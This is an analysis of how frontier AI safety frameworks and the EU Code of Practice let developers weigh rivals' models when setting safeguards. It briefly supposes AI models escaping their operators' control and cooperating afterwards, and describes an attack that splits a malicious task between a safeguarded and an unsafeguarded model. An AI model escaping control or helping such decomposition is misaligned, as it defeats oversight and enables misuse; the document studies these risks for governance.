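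OpenAI had no such clause in 2023 and added one in April 2025. It requires stronger proof than Anthropic's did, because OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that a rival has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, whereas Anthropic could act on a forecast. OpenAI must also announce the change publicly, conclude that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

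The trigger is still broad enough to cover a system that a rival has developed but not released, although outsiders would struggle to assess such a system and attackers would have to steal it to use it. When OpenAI announced the clause, it mentioned only a rival that "releases" a high-risk system.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a Critical model if a rival had released a similar one. The clause does allow this, because it mentions both levels, but only under the conditions above. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can also take competitors into account without those conditions. When it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", which means rivals' models that have crossed the thresholds and any public evidence of their safeguards. The group could therefore accept weaker protection as sufficient without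 declaring an adjustment. The main check on that would be OpenAI's general promise to publish its reasoning for major releases.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its May 2026 document on legal duties, has no adjustment clause. Under it, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels without adding further protection. If OpenAI used the adjustment clause in the *Preparedness Framework*, it would still have to follow the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which does not excuse weaker safeguards because a competitor's are weaker.

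Google DeepMind's framework had no such provision in 2024. Under the February 2025 version, whether the company adopted its protocols depended partly on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The company removed that sentence in September 2025 but kept the idea for security, meaning the protection of a model's files against theft. The company may recommend a lower security level if a model has no capabilities "meaningfully different" from those of publicly available models with weaker security. This is the most convincing use of the comparison, since a thief gains little by stealing a model when an equally good one is easier to obtain. The EU Code of Practice also allows some comparison with open models for security. In a note dated 17 April 2026, added to its September announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) describes version 3.1 of the framework, which introduced a new class of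 capability levels in certain domains.

| Policy | What allows weaker protection | What the company promises in return |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1 (2023) | An "extreme emergency" | To consult government authorities |
| Anthropic, versions 2.0 to 2.2 (2024–2025) | A rival passes a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | To acknowledge the overall risk and press for US regulation |
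| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | A rival has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | To confirm this, announce the change, add no meaningful risk and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, version 2 (February 2025) | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | Nothing in that passage |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) | Public models are about as capable and have weaker security | Nothing in that passage |

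### Anthropic's version 3

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy gave competitors a larger role. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the earlier policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protection in place before a model reached the next level. The 2024 clause was an exception to that commitment. Semafor reported in February 2026 that under the new version Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The position of competitors now helps determine whether Anthropic pauses at all, so the company has less need for an exception.

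The contents pages of Anthropic's version 3.0 and version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, both list an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". One of AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaints about the company is that version 3 "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when Anthropic cannot provide enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei answered Calvin's list of complaints at length, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces this one in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

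Version 3 does improve disclosure. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the new risk reports should give the overall picture even when a model poses absolute risk but adds little marginal risk. A reader who sees both absolute and marginal risk can tell whether the marginal risk is low because the model is safe or because competitors' models are dangerous. In the May 2025 wording, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk only if it lowered its safeguards, whereas the risk reports appear on a regular schedule.

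### Whether anyone has used a clause

No developer appears to have announced that it was lowering its safeguards under one of these clauses. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news item published in November, cites the Financial Times for the claim that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy shortly before its stock market listing. It does not identify the part, but the Financial Times headline refers to fears about Anthropic's own AI advances, which would fit a capability threshold better than a provision about competitors.

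Announcements in the autumn of 2026 suggested a move towards stronger protection. OpenAI said in September that Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity required stronger safeguards, and in November its *Managing frontier AI risk* described several layers of protection, from sandboxes during research to monitoring after release. Mathur reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. Amodei stressed that this was a long delay when rivals are only a few months apart.

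The lack of announcements is good evidence only about companies that promised to make them, as OpenAI did in its clause. Google DeepMind and Microsoft made no such promise in the passages that allow the comparison, so either could have given weight to a rival's model without the public learning of it.

### The developers' argument and its assumptions

OpenAI argues that a rival's release of a model without safeguards would raise the baseline risk and "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards". In its 2025 wording, Anthropic said that if this happened, the increase in risk attributable to Anthropic would be small. Google DeepMind says some protections work for society only if all relevant organisations provide similar ones.

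Safeguards also require money and time. The framework texts do not mention competitive disadvantage, though Williams and colleagues suspect it matters to the companies. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A company with this overhead has less computing power for its customers than it would without it, which is a disadvantage if its rivals don't have the same overhead.

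The argument assumes that attackers always use the most helpful model available. Let m be an attacker's chance of success with a capable model that has no safeguards, and s the lower chance when the safeguards are on. A rival has already released an equally capable model without safeguards. If a is the share of attackers who would find that model and switch to it, then

average success while the company keeps its safeguards = a × m + (1 − a) × s

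average success after the company drops them = m

increase = (1 − a) × (m − s)

If every attacker would switch, a is 1 and the increase is zero, as the developers claim. If m is 6%, s is 2% and only half would switch, the average is 4% while the company keeps its safeguards and 6% after it drops them. Dropping them would raise the risk by 50%, even though the rival's model was available all along.

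Williams and colleagues list three conditions for the claim to hold, two of which determine a. Attackers must know about the rival's model, and they must be able to switch to it easily. Williams and colleagues consider both conditions questionable, because attackers may choose a famous model over a more dangerous one they have not heard of, and because an open-weight model can be awkward to run for somebody used to a chatbot. OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment and share its evidence, but attackers could learn from the announcement which rival model lacks protection.

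The remaining condition is that attackers gain nothing from using the two models together. The paper describes this condition as unlikely to hold and cites Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), who showed that an attacker can split a task, giving the hard but innocent-looking parts to a strong model that refuses malicious requests and the easy but malicious parts to a weaker model that does not. If two unprotected models have different strengths, dropping the safeguards on the second can raise the success rate above m, and the increase is then greater than zero even if every attacker knows about both.

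The reasoning applies mainly to misuse. When a chatbot gives bad medical advice or encourages a user's delusions, the harm grows with the number of people who use it, so a second careless company adds to the harm done by the first. Loss-of-control risks also add up. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping its operators' control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99%, nearly double. Williams and colleagues add that several escaped models might also cooperate.

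### What a company would have to know about its rival

Even for misuse, a company needs reliable information about the rival to apply the argument. It has to establish that the rival's model has crossed a capability threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker than its own, and that lowering its own would not meaningfully increase the total risk. The frameworks do not explain how companies would do this.

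Developers struggle to measure even their own models' capabilities. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger safeguards without having determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. To assess a rival's model, a company may have only the rival's publications, which may be incomplete, exaggerated, or based on tests that are not comparable. Rivals also keep some safeguards secret, and an outsider cannot infer all of them from a model's answers. Two companies may use different safeguards that protect equally well.

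A company that overestimates its rival's capabilities or underestimates its rival's safeguards will conclude that it can safely relax its own safeguards. The opposite mistakes would lead it to keep unnecessary safeguards, which costs money but does not endanger the public. Commercial pressure pushes companies towards the first kind of mistake, and Williams and colleagues add that companies may be biased towards overrating their own safeguards.

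Joint testing could reduce the uncertainty, and OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated some of each other's models in 2025. Open-weight models are easier to assess because a company can test them itself. It would still be unclear how much extra risk counts as "meaningful", OpenAI's term, or "small", the term in Anthropic's 2025 policy. The company that wants to relax its safeguards defines the term.

### Races to the bottom and boiling frogs

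Another objection is that, even with perfect information, the least responsible developer sets the standard for the industry if every company may adjust to the weakest competitor. Williams and colleagues call the rapid version of this a "race to the bottom", in which one defector leads the others to cut their safeguards at once.

OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than its rival is meant to stop companies from repeatedly weakening their safeguards to match one another, and it does limit how far safeguards can fall. If every company had the same condition, none could match a rival with weaker safeguards. They could all settle just above that rival's level, however, and a second rival with still weaker safeguards would allow another round of cuts. Anthropic's 2025 clause had no such condition.

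In the "boiling frog" scenario, risk builds up slowly. Each company cuts its safeguards in a way that adds only a little risk, and nobody notices the total unless someone also measures against a fixed baseline.

Other industries also use comparative standards, but usually with a different reference point. European transport regulators apply a principle called GAMAB, a French abbreviation for "globally at least as good", under which a new system must be no more dangerous than the best existing ones. Under an adjustment clause, the reference point is instead a competitor with weak protection. Williams and colleagues remark that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

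The paper also warns of legal trouble. A company that installs a safeguard and later removes it has shown that it knew about the risk. The paper also gives the example of a worker who is exposed to asbestos in five mines, where exposure in any two would have caused the disease. Each mine owner can truthfully argue that the worker would have fallen ill without that owner's mine, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold every owner liable. An AI company that argued in its defence that its rivals offered the same help could also be held liable, though the paper does not attempt a full legal analysis.

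### Krueger's objection and the replies

In 2026, David Krueger, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter The Real AI, rejected marginal risk as a basis for AI policy. He gave the example of a laboratory that does dangerous virus research with security so poor that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Its conduct would not be acceptable just because another laboratory was equally careless. He also argued that the concept discourages cooperation. In his view, developers should agree not to build systems with unacceptable risks, and a rule that excuses each of them separately makes the dangerous outcome normal.

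Krueger's laboratory comparison supports his case on loss of control more strongly than his case on misuse. Two leaky laboratories are separate sources of infection, so their risks add up, as the risks of two uncontrollable AI systems would. But a second chatbot that gives a terrorist the same instructions as the first may add little risk.

Krueger's practical objections apply more widely. A company can make its marginal risk look small by dividing its progress into smaller releases. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%, although each can report a small increase. He also argued that with only three to ten leading developers, one company's share could be no less than a tenth of the total, which is still unacceptable if the total is a serious chance of human extinction.

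One reader disputed the last calculation. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone, and the first such system has a 10% chance of being safe. The chance of disaster is (1 − 0.2³) × 0.9, or 89.28%. With two developers it is (1 − 0.2²) × 0.9, or 86.4%. The third developer therefore adds only 2.88 percentage points, far less than a third of the total, because the other two would probably cause the disaster anyway.

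Krueger accepted the correction and said that his simpler estimate was more accurate for smaller risks. That is correct. If three developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the total risk is about 2.97%, and the third developer adds 0.98 percentage points, almost exactly a third of the total. Krueger also noted that developers use similar technology, so their risks are probably correlated, which reduces the risk an additional developer adds. But extra competition may make all developers more reckless.

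The correction supports his larger point more than it weakens it. In the reader's example, the third developer could truthfully report a marginal risk below 3 points when the chance of catastrophe was 89%. A rule based only on marginal risk would be most lenient when the total risk was greatest.

Another reader replied that nobody justifies building advanced AI on the grounds that the marginal risk is low. The reader said people join companies such as Anthropic because they believe their work improves the odds of a good future. Krueger answered that he was criticising institutions for adopting marginal risk as a standard, whatever their employees' motives. The reader's point still raises a difficulty for him, because a careful developer that withdrew might leave the field to careless ones. But this is an argument for taking part, and it is weaker if the careful developer lowers its safeguards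 to match the others.

One possible fix Krueger mentions is to limit how fast a developer may increase marginal risk over time, which he had not seen anyone propose. Developers could not get around such a limit by making smaller releases. But it would have to cover all developers together, because ten companies that each stayed within an individual limit could still raise total risk ten times as fast as one company.

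## Meta's test of unique enablement and its later revision

Krueger objected to rules that excuse each developer because the others are just as dangerous. Meta had such a rule for its highest level of risk. In its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, Meta (2025) promised to stop developing any model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, unless it could reduce the risk. A model that only matched a rival's could hardly meet that description. Meta removed the phrase from most of its thresholds in April 2026.

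### The critical and high levels in version 1.1

Meta worked backwards from six catastrophic outcomes, three in cybersecurity and three involving chemical or biological weapons. For each outcome, it wrote one or more threat scenarios describing how attackers might cause it, and listed abilities a model would need to help them. In one scenario, small groups with low or moderate skill reliably carry out complex laboratory procedures. In another, a model runs an online scam from grooming the victim to moving the money, for much less than criminals charge on the black market.

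A model was critical if it would uniquely enable at least one scenario and Meta could not mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. According to the appendix, a uniquely enabling model was "an essential controlling factor" in an outcome, and a model was critical if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Lawyers call this a but-for test, because it depends on whether the harm would have happened but for the model.

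Meta rated a model high if it gave "significant uplift" towards a scenario by making people much better at key tasks, but did not enable anyone to carry out the whole scenario. For example, a model that got a novice past one difficult step but not the others might be high. It would be critical if it got the novice through every step and nothing else could. Meta would not release a high model until it had reduced the risk to moderate. It acknowledged that the science of evaluation could not yet provide definitive numbers for uplift, so senior managers would approve the final rating after consulting experts.

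A critical rating could also be temporary. Meta would pause development and look for other obstacles between the scenario and the catastrophe. If it found any, it would add them to the framework as new scenarios, and the model's rating could then drop to high.

### Two equally capable models

Suppose that novices always fail at a dangerous task with older tools, and that 20 in 100 succeed with model A. If A is the only model of its kind, the scenario would not occur without it, so A is critical. Now suppose that another company releases model B, which gives novices the same help. If either model were unavailable, novices would use the other and 20 in 100 would still succeed. Neither model is therefore critical, although the two companies together have raised the success rate from 0 to 20 in 100.

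Let r be the success rate with a given set of models available. Then

but-for contribution of A = r(A and B) − r(B only) = 20 − 20 = 0

but-for contribution of B = r(A and B) − r(A only) = 20 − 20 = 0

joint contribution = r(A and B) − r(neither) = 20 − 0 = 20

The individual contributions add up to zero, so no company is responsible for an increase that plainly happened. Each mine owner in the asbestos example could use the same defense.

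Model A is critical when it is released but stops being critical when model B appears, even though A has not changed. A model can also be better than B and still not count as critical. If 15 in 100 novices succeed with B and 20 in 100 succeed with A, A raises the success rate by 5 percentage points, but the scenario would still occur without A.

The high risk level might also miss a model that the critical level misses. Meta defined an uplift study as an experiment whose control group has only existing resources, including "existing AI models". If the control group can use model A, people using model B, which is no more capable, will do no better, and the study will find no uplift. Meta could then rate B moderate risk and release it. Its reviewers also considered other evidence and might have seen the problem, but the written thresholds gave them no reason to act on it.

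Meta also reasoned that if its model does not uniquely enable an essential part of an attack, nobody can use the model to cause the catastrophe, because that part is still a barrier. This is true if the model cannot do that part, but false if both Meta's model and a rival's can, because the barrier is then gone.

The framework's scope had a similar gap. In the introduction, Meta applied the framework to models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, but the appendix defined frontier AI as models that exceed them. Under the appendix definition, a model that only matched the most advanced ones would have been outside the framework.

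### Meta's reasons and the critics' readings

Meta called its approach "outcomes-led". It wanted to avoid "over-ascribing" risk to a model because of one capability, since people can use the same capability for good or harm. It expected the outcomes it wanted to prevent to change less than the technology, which would make the thresholds more durable. It also did not want to hold back models that posed no catastrophic risk and could bring large benefits. Meta intended to keep releasing models openly, partly because outside researchers can examine open models themselves.

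These reasons support starting from outcomes better than they support the word "uniquely". A developer can write the same scenarios and ask whether its model would enable an attacker to carry them out, without asking whether another model would too. The best defence of the word is that the critical level carried the heaviest penalty, which is hard to justify if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. This is the usual argument for a post-AI baseline, and it has the same weaknesses here.

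Within days of the framework's publication, the Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025) questioned how to interpret "uniquely". The advocacy group asked whether a model would still count if another model enabled the same scenario, or if a small group of human experts could also design the weapon. Meta's appendix is fairly clear that the model would not count in the first case, because the scenario would occur anyway. In the second case, the answer depends on the scenario. If it concerns unskilled attackers, experts elsewhere matter only if the attackers can recruit them.

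The Center for AI Policy also objected that a model had to possess all of the abilities a scenario required, so a model that helped with only one important step could escape some of the mitigations. This is true of the critical level, but a model that provided a large improvement on one step could still have reached the high level.

One commenter on an online forum argued that the critical and high levels were hard to tell apart. The commenter reasoned that some attacks are already possible at a high price, so any model that makes one cheaper uniquely enables it for attackers with a smaller budget, and every high model would then be critical. The argument works best for the cyber scenarios, which included a cost far below black-market prices, though a model that lowered costs only slightly would not have met them. It is weaker for the biological scenarios, which did not set a price. Another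 commenter noticed that Meta could avoid the critical level by narrowing the "proposed deployment context" until it could mitigate the risk.

### What changed in version 2

Version 2 of Meta's framework, renamed the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, has a change log dated 7 April 2026. Meta announced the framework the next day in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), together with a new model, Muse Spark. In July, Meta was still assessing its models under version 2.

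| Clause | Version 1.1 (February 2025) | Version 2 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk |
| Response to critical | "Stop development" | "Develop with Mitigations" |
| High | Significant uplift, but no scenario enabled | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario |
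| Response to high | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Uniquely enabling | An essential controlling factor, without which the scenario would not occur | An essential controlling factor |
| Net new outcome | Impossible with existing tools and resources | Impossible with existing tools and resources "but without access to general-purpose AI" |
| Cost of a cyberattack | Far below black-market prices, or completed quickly | Far less money or time than attackers would need without frontier AI |
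| Control group in uplift studies | Includes existing AI models | Includes existing AI models |

In version 2, Meta promises to record a justification in the change log whenever it modifies the framework. It notes in the log that "substantially contribute to" replaced "uniquely enable" as the primary standard for the high and critical levels, but gives no reason. In the announcement, Meta calls the new framework "more rigorous" and does not mention the replacement.

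Meta also changed "would" to "could", which lowers the standard of proof. Version 1.1 required assessors to conclude that a scenario would not happen without the model, while version 2 requires them to conclude only that the model could contribute substantially to one.

In exchange, Meta softened its responses to the risk ratings. A high rating used to mean "do not release", but Meta may now deploy a high-risk model once safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower. The change is smaller than it looks, because under version 1.1 Meta was already supposed to reduce a high-risk model to moderate, and it could release a moderate-risk model.

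The revision keeps the phrase "uniquely enable" in one branch of the critical level, but the phrase no longer determines whether a model needs safeguards before release. Any model that uniquely enables a scenario also contributes to it substantially, so it is rated at least high, and the conditions for deployment are the same at the high and critical levels. The branch still matters for development, since Meta must control the risk of a critical model before it continues work on it. Meta also deleted the sentence about "this particular model" from the definition. Two equally capable models might still both fail the uniqueness test, because "essential" suggests that nothing else would do, but the definition is no longer explicit on this point.

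Version 2 also applies to more models. It covers any model trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, and any model that is probably as advanced as one Meta has already found capable of contributing substantially to a catastrophe. A model can meet either condition without being better than its rivals.

### What "substantially contribute" means

Meta's appendix defines the phrase to mean that the model is "a material factor in a given outcome", which resembles "materially contribute" in California's SB 53. If "material factor" has its everyday meaning, the definition solves the problem of two equal models. Two people who push a car off a cliff are both material factors in the fall, even if either could have done it alone.

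The definition does not include a baseline. A company could therefore argue that its model was not material to an attack that would have succeeded with someone else's model. Other parts of version 2 are inconsistent about the baseline. For chemical and biological weapons, Meta looks for "a material increase in risk", which implies a baseline without specifying it. Where possible, it also compares scores with levels, such as expert performance, that would remove existing bottlenecks. The cyber scenarios refer to a world without frontier AI, while the uplift studies give the control group existing AI models. A model equal to its rivals could therefore show no uplift in a study of novices and still have its full effect counted in a cyber scenario.

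For hacking, Meta avoids most of this difficulty by setting pass marks. It gives the model ten attempts at each of a set of simple, self-contained challenges, and the model stays at "moderate or lower" if it succeeds on fewer than 75% in every category. The test is sensitive because a model with a 13% chance on each independent attempt has a 1 − 0.87¹⁰, or roughly 75%, chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Meta provisionally rates a model above the mark as high and will not deploy it until it has been tested on harder tasks, such as breaking into a company-sized network without triggering its alarms.

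Meta also defines "historical rates" of AI progress, a phrase that Google DeepMind left vague. A model would have to reach the top of new benchmarks in several fields, such as mathematics and scientific knowledge, within six months of their release. This would have to happen on at least two of the latest benchmarks in each field within 18 months. A developer can apply this rule using public records, without recreating the conditions of an earlier year.

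### Net new outcomes and the reference class

The "net new" criterion determines which catastrophic outcomes the framework covers. Under version 1.1, an outcome qualified only if nobody could currently achieve it with existing tools, which could include AI models. If a rival's model made an attack possible, the outcome might stop being net new. Meta had said that it might remove outcomes that no longer met its criteria, so it could have dropped the outcome from the framework just as the attack became possible.

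Meta closed most of this gap by excluding general-purpose AI from the baseline. OpenAI had adopted a similar exclusion a year earlier, but for "frontier AI". Specialised protein-design software is AI but not general-purpose AI, so under Meta's wording it seems to remain among the existing tools. This matters for novel biological weapons because Meta lists the use of biodesign tools among the abilities that could help experts make them. The criterion also keeps the word "currently", so improvements in laboratory equipment or ordinary software would still raise the baseline.

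Meta's reference class is a group of comparable models from Meta and other companies. Meta chooses them early in development based on expected abilities, planned deployment and computing power, then uses them to track the new model's progress, anticipate risks and decide which assessments to run. Under version 1.1, the safeguards on existing models in the class also helped to shape Meta's mitigation strategy, so weak safeguards on other models could influence Meta's own. The corresponding passage in version 2 omits this, although Meta still uses the class to judge whether available safeguards would be applicable.

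Version 2 requires Meta to test the reference class and publish the results next to the new model's, so readers can see both the model's own scores and its lead over the reference class. The framework does not tell assessors to subtract one score from the other.

### How Meta has applied version 2

The first test came with Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026. Meta rated Muse Spark high for chemical and biological risk before safeguards, because it could not rule out that the model would substantially contribute to a threat scenario. Meta was concerned that the model substantially outperformed human experts on biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. It rated cybersecurity and loss of control moderate or lower.

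Muse Spark had little lead over its rivals in biology. On a test of practical virology, it scored 49.7%, against 49.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 46.9% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta also compared it with open-weight models on tasks closer to real attacks. Muse Spark scored 66.7 on chemical threats, 50.0 on biological threats and 92.0 on carrying out an operation. One of the open-weight models, which Meta does not name, scored 53.3, 56.3 and 92.0 on the same tasks. Anyone with that model could have got much of the same help without Muse Spark, so a but-for test would probably not have classed Muse Spark as critical. An uplift study that gave the control group the unnamed model might have found little improvement. Version 2 still classed Muse Spark as high, and Meta had to add protections before release.

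Meta's protections were stronger than its rivals' on at least one measure, the share of refusals or safe answers on a biological benchmark. Meta had given 80% as an example of an acceptable minimum. Muse Spark's deployed system scored 98.0%, while GPT-5.4 scored 75.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 59.2%. The comparison somewhat favors Meta, because it tested its own model with the finished product's safeguards and the others through their APIs.

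Meta's cybersecurity rating changed in July. According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), the company could no longer rule out a high rating in that field before safeguards. The new model was much better at hacking than its predecessor but worse than two rivals, as the percentages of tasks solved at the first attempt show:

| Test | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
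|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 65.4 | 92.9 | 95.0 | 100.0 |
| CyberGym | 43.5 | 59.0 | 78.8 | 81.8 |
| CyScenarioBench | 0.0 | 0.5 | 16.6 | 26.0 |

This is the clearest case where the new wording made a difference. A model that trails two others on every test in the table is unlikely to meet the unique enablement test, at least while attackers can get past the other models' safeguards. Meta still treated it as high risk and added protections for developers who use it through an interface.

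Comparing a model with its reference class can also show that a pass mark is lenient. For loss of control, Meta's example of an acceptable result was a score of at most 50% on a test of harmful actions by AI agents. Muse Spark met this with 47.7%, but Meta reported 0% for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 1.1%.

Meta promises to train open-weight models further in the dangerous fields before rating their risk, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a copy of the model card for one of Meta's open-weight models, lists that model's chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower.

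Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) assesses a variant of Muse Spark that uses more computing power on each answer. It covers only the variant's "incremental risk" over the original and a selection of the earlier tests. The score on practical virology rose from 49.7% to 51.9%, and the score on human pathogens from 55.7% to 60.9%. Meta considered these gains within the range expected for existing frontier models. It did not repeat the hacking tests that require a model to use tools, because users of the chat product could not give the variant any. Meta kept the original's high rating for chemical and biological risk and required the same safeguards, although the variant might have looked harmless if rated by these small increases alone.

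## Comparison models and the state of the art in the EU Code of Practice

When Meta assessed a variant of Muse Spark, it repeated only some of the tests it had run on the original. The EU Code of Practice formally allows a provider (the EU's term for a developer) to skip some duties in such cases if it shows that the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. Meta has not signed the Code, and it uses its own reference class to track progress, not to skip duties.

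Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to the European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which still offered the July 2025 text in September 2026. Williams and colleagues found that six companies, these five and Meta, refer to competitors' models in their safety frameworks. The five signatories therefore have to reconcile those passages with the Code.

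### The AI Act's definition of systemic risk

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, whose drafting was led by the independent experts Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, deals only with systemic risk and quotes the definition in Article 3(65) of the AI Act. A systemic risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models.

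The word "match" means that a model as capable as the most advanced one has high-impact capabilities, even if a rival got there first. The definition still contains a baseline, because a risk is not specific to the most advanced models if a search engine or a much weaker model poses it to the same degree. That baseline moves as the technology improves, so a model that falls far behind could drop out of the literal definition without having changed. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU currently treats models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations as posing systemic risk, and this fixed threshold limits the effect in practice.

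### Where the chapter compares a model with something else

| Comparison | What it decides |
|---|---|
| The model and the most advanced general-purpose models | Whether the provider has duties concerning systemic risk |
| Attackers' abilities with the model and an unstated baseline ("significantly lowering the barriers to entry") | Whether an effect counts as a weapons risk |
| The provider's future models and its existing ones | Which forecasts the provider includes in its framework |
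| The model and "similar models" from any company | Which risks to look for, which tools to use in tests, and whether an incident elsewhere calls for a review |
| The model and others on the market | Background information for the risk analysis |
| The model and the provider's own risk tiers | Whether the risk is acceptable |
| The model and the provider's other models | How the provider describes it, and whether it needs a fresh report every six months |
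| The model with safeguards and the same model at full ability | What the AI Office, the EU's enforcement body, learns about the safeguards |
| Test scores and human results, other versions or other test settings | How the AI Office can interpret the scores |
| The systemic risk landscape with and without the model | Which material changes the provider reports |
| The model and open-weight models | Whether the security duties apply |
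| The model and a safe reference model | Whether some testing and reporting duties apply |

Only the last two comparisons exempt a provider from duties it would otherwise have. The chapter never tells providers to subtract the risk that competitors' models already pose. It mentions market analyses of other models' capabilities as a possible source of background information. It also lists human uplift studies as a possible test but does not specify what the control group may use.

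### Risk tiers that the provider sets for itself

Before releasing a model in the EU, a signatory identifies its systemic risks, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and go through the process again. The estimate can be as simple as a rating of "moderate". Every signatory has to consider four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

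For each of the four risks, the provider defines risk tiers in its framework. The tiers must describe capabilities, be measurable, and include at least one that the model has not reached. The provider must explain how it uses the tiers and why this keeps the risk acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin, because tests may miss some of the model's abilities and attackers may get around its safeguards.

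The chapter sets no maximum probability of disaster and no baseline for the tiers. A provider could define a tier by comparison with the tools available in 2021, as OpenAI does, or only by what a model can do. A tier based on the model's lead over its rivals would be harder to defend, because the provider would have to justify how the tier keeps the risk acceptable, and a small lead over dangerous models does not show that it does.

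CSET sees the main protection in the requirement that providers decide in advance how much risk they will accept, which should stop them from relaxing their standards when a release is near. This protection is limited, because a provider may update its framework and has until two weeks before a release to confirm which version applies. The provider must record its reasons for an update in a changelog and send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days, so the regulator would at least see a late change.

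Martino Lena (2026) objects in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the AI Office enforces the rules using definitions that providers partly write themselves and that are hard to compare. Companies decide what "safe" means and when they have tested enough, and in her view nobody makes them disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would show the choices without dictating them. The choice of baseline would fit well in this taxonomy. The Code already requires providers to justify their tiers to the AI Office, but the public may see only a summary.

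### The "similarly safe or safer" rule, step by step

The provider applies the rule to one systemic risk at a time, so a model may qualify for biology and fail to qualify for hacking. It starts by choosing a reference model, which has to meet three conditions:

1. The reference model was on the market before the chapter came out on 10 July 2025, or it has completed the full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received the report on it.
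2. The provider knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. The chapter assumes this for the provider's own models, and for any other model if the provider has all the information that a full assessment would need, including the parameters.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

These conditions rule out most competitors' models. A provider rarely knows enough about a rival's closed model. It can download an open-weight model, but that model must also have been on the market before July 2025 or have been through the Code's process, which developers outside the Code have no obligation to follow. So the reference model will usually be the provider's own earlier model.

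The provider must then show that the new model is similar to the reference model. It looks for ways the new model could cause harm, and must not foresee any that differ materially from those of the reference model. It also runs quick, up-to-date benchmarks, and the new model must not score higher than the reference model on any of them, apart from a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk. It must also know of no difference in design, capabilities or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially.

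The tolerance in the benchmark step is unavoidable because a new model identical to the reference model would still score higher on at least one of ten independent benchmarks 99.9% of the time by chance (1 − 0.5¹⁰, ignoring ties).

The chapter does not specify how large a "negligible" margin is. Suppose the reference model answers 50% of 200 questions correctly and the new model 53%. Each score has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, and if the results are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points. The 3-point gain could be noise, but the true gain could also be as large as 13 points, so a cautious provider would not yet call the models similar. The chapter favours caution, because it requires providers to allow for measurement error with "a sufficiently wide safety margin". The provider would need about 5,000 questions to reduce the standard error of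 the difference to 1 point.

| Duty | Usual rule | Exemption for a similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | Qualified independent evaluators test the model | For the risk in question |
| Outside testing after release | Independent evaluators get free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | For the risk in question |
| Regular updates | The AI Office gets a new report on the company's most capable models at least every six months | If the model qualifies for every risk the provider has identified |
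| Published summary of the model's report | The provider publishes one if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | Yes |
| Published summary of the framework | The same condition | If all the company's models qualify |

The provider must still run its own tests, decide whether the risk is acceptable, maintain safeguards, report serious incidents and send the AI Office a report on the model. That report must explain why both the reference model and the new model meet the conditions. METR (2025) included a section on the rule in an example framework that companies can adapt to the Code.

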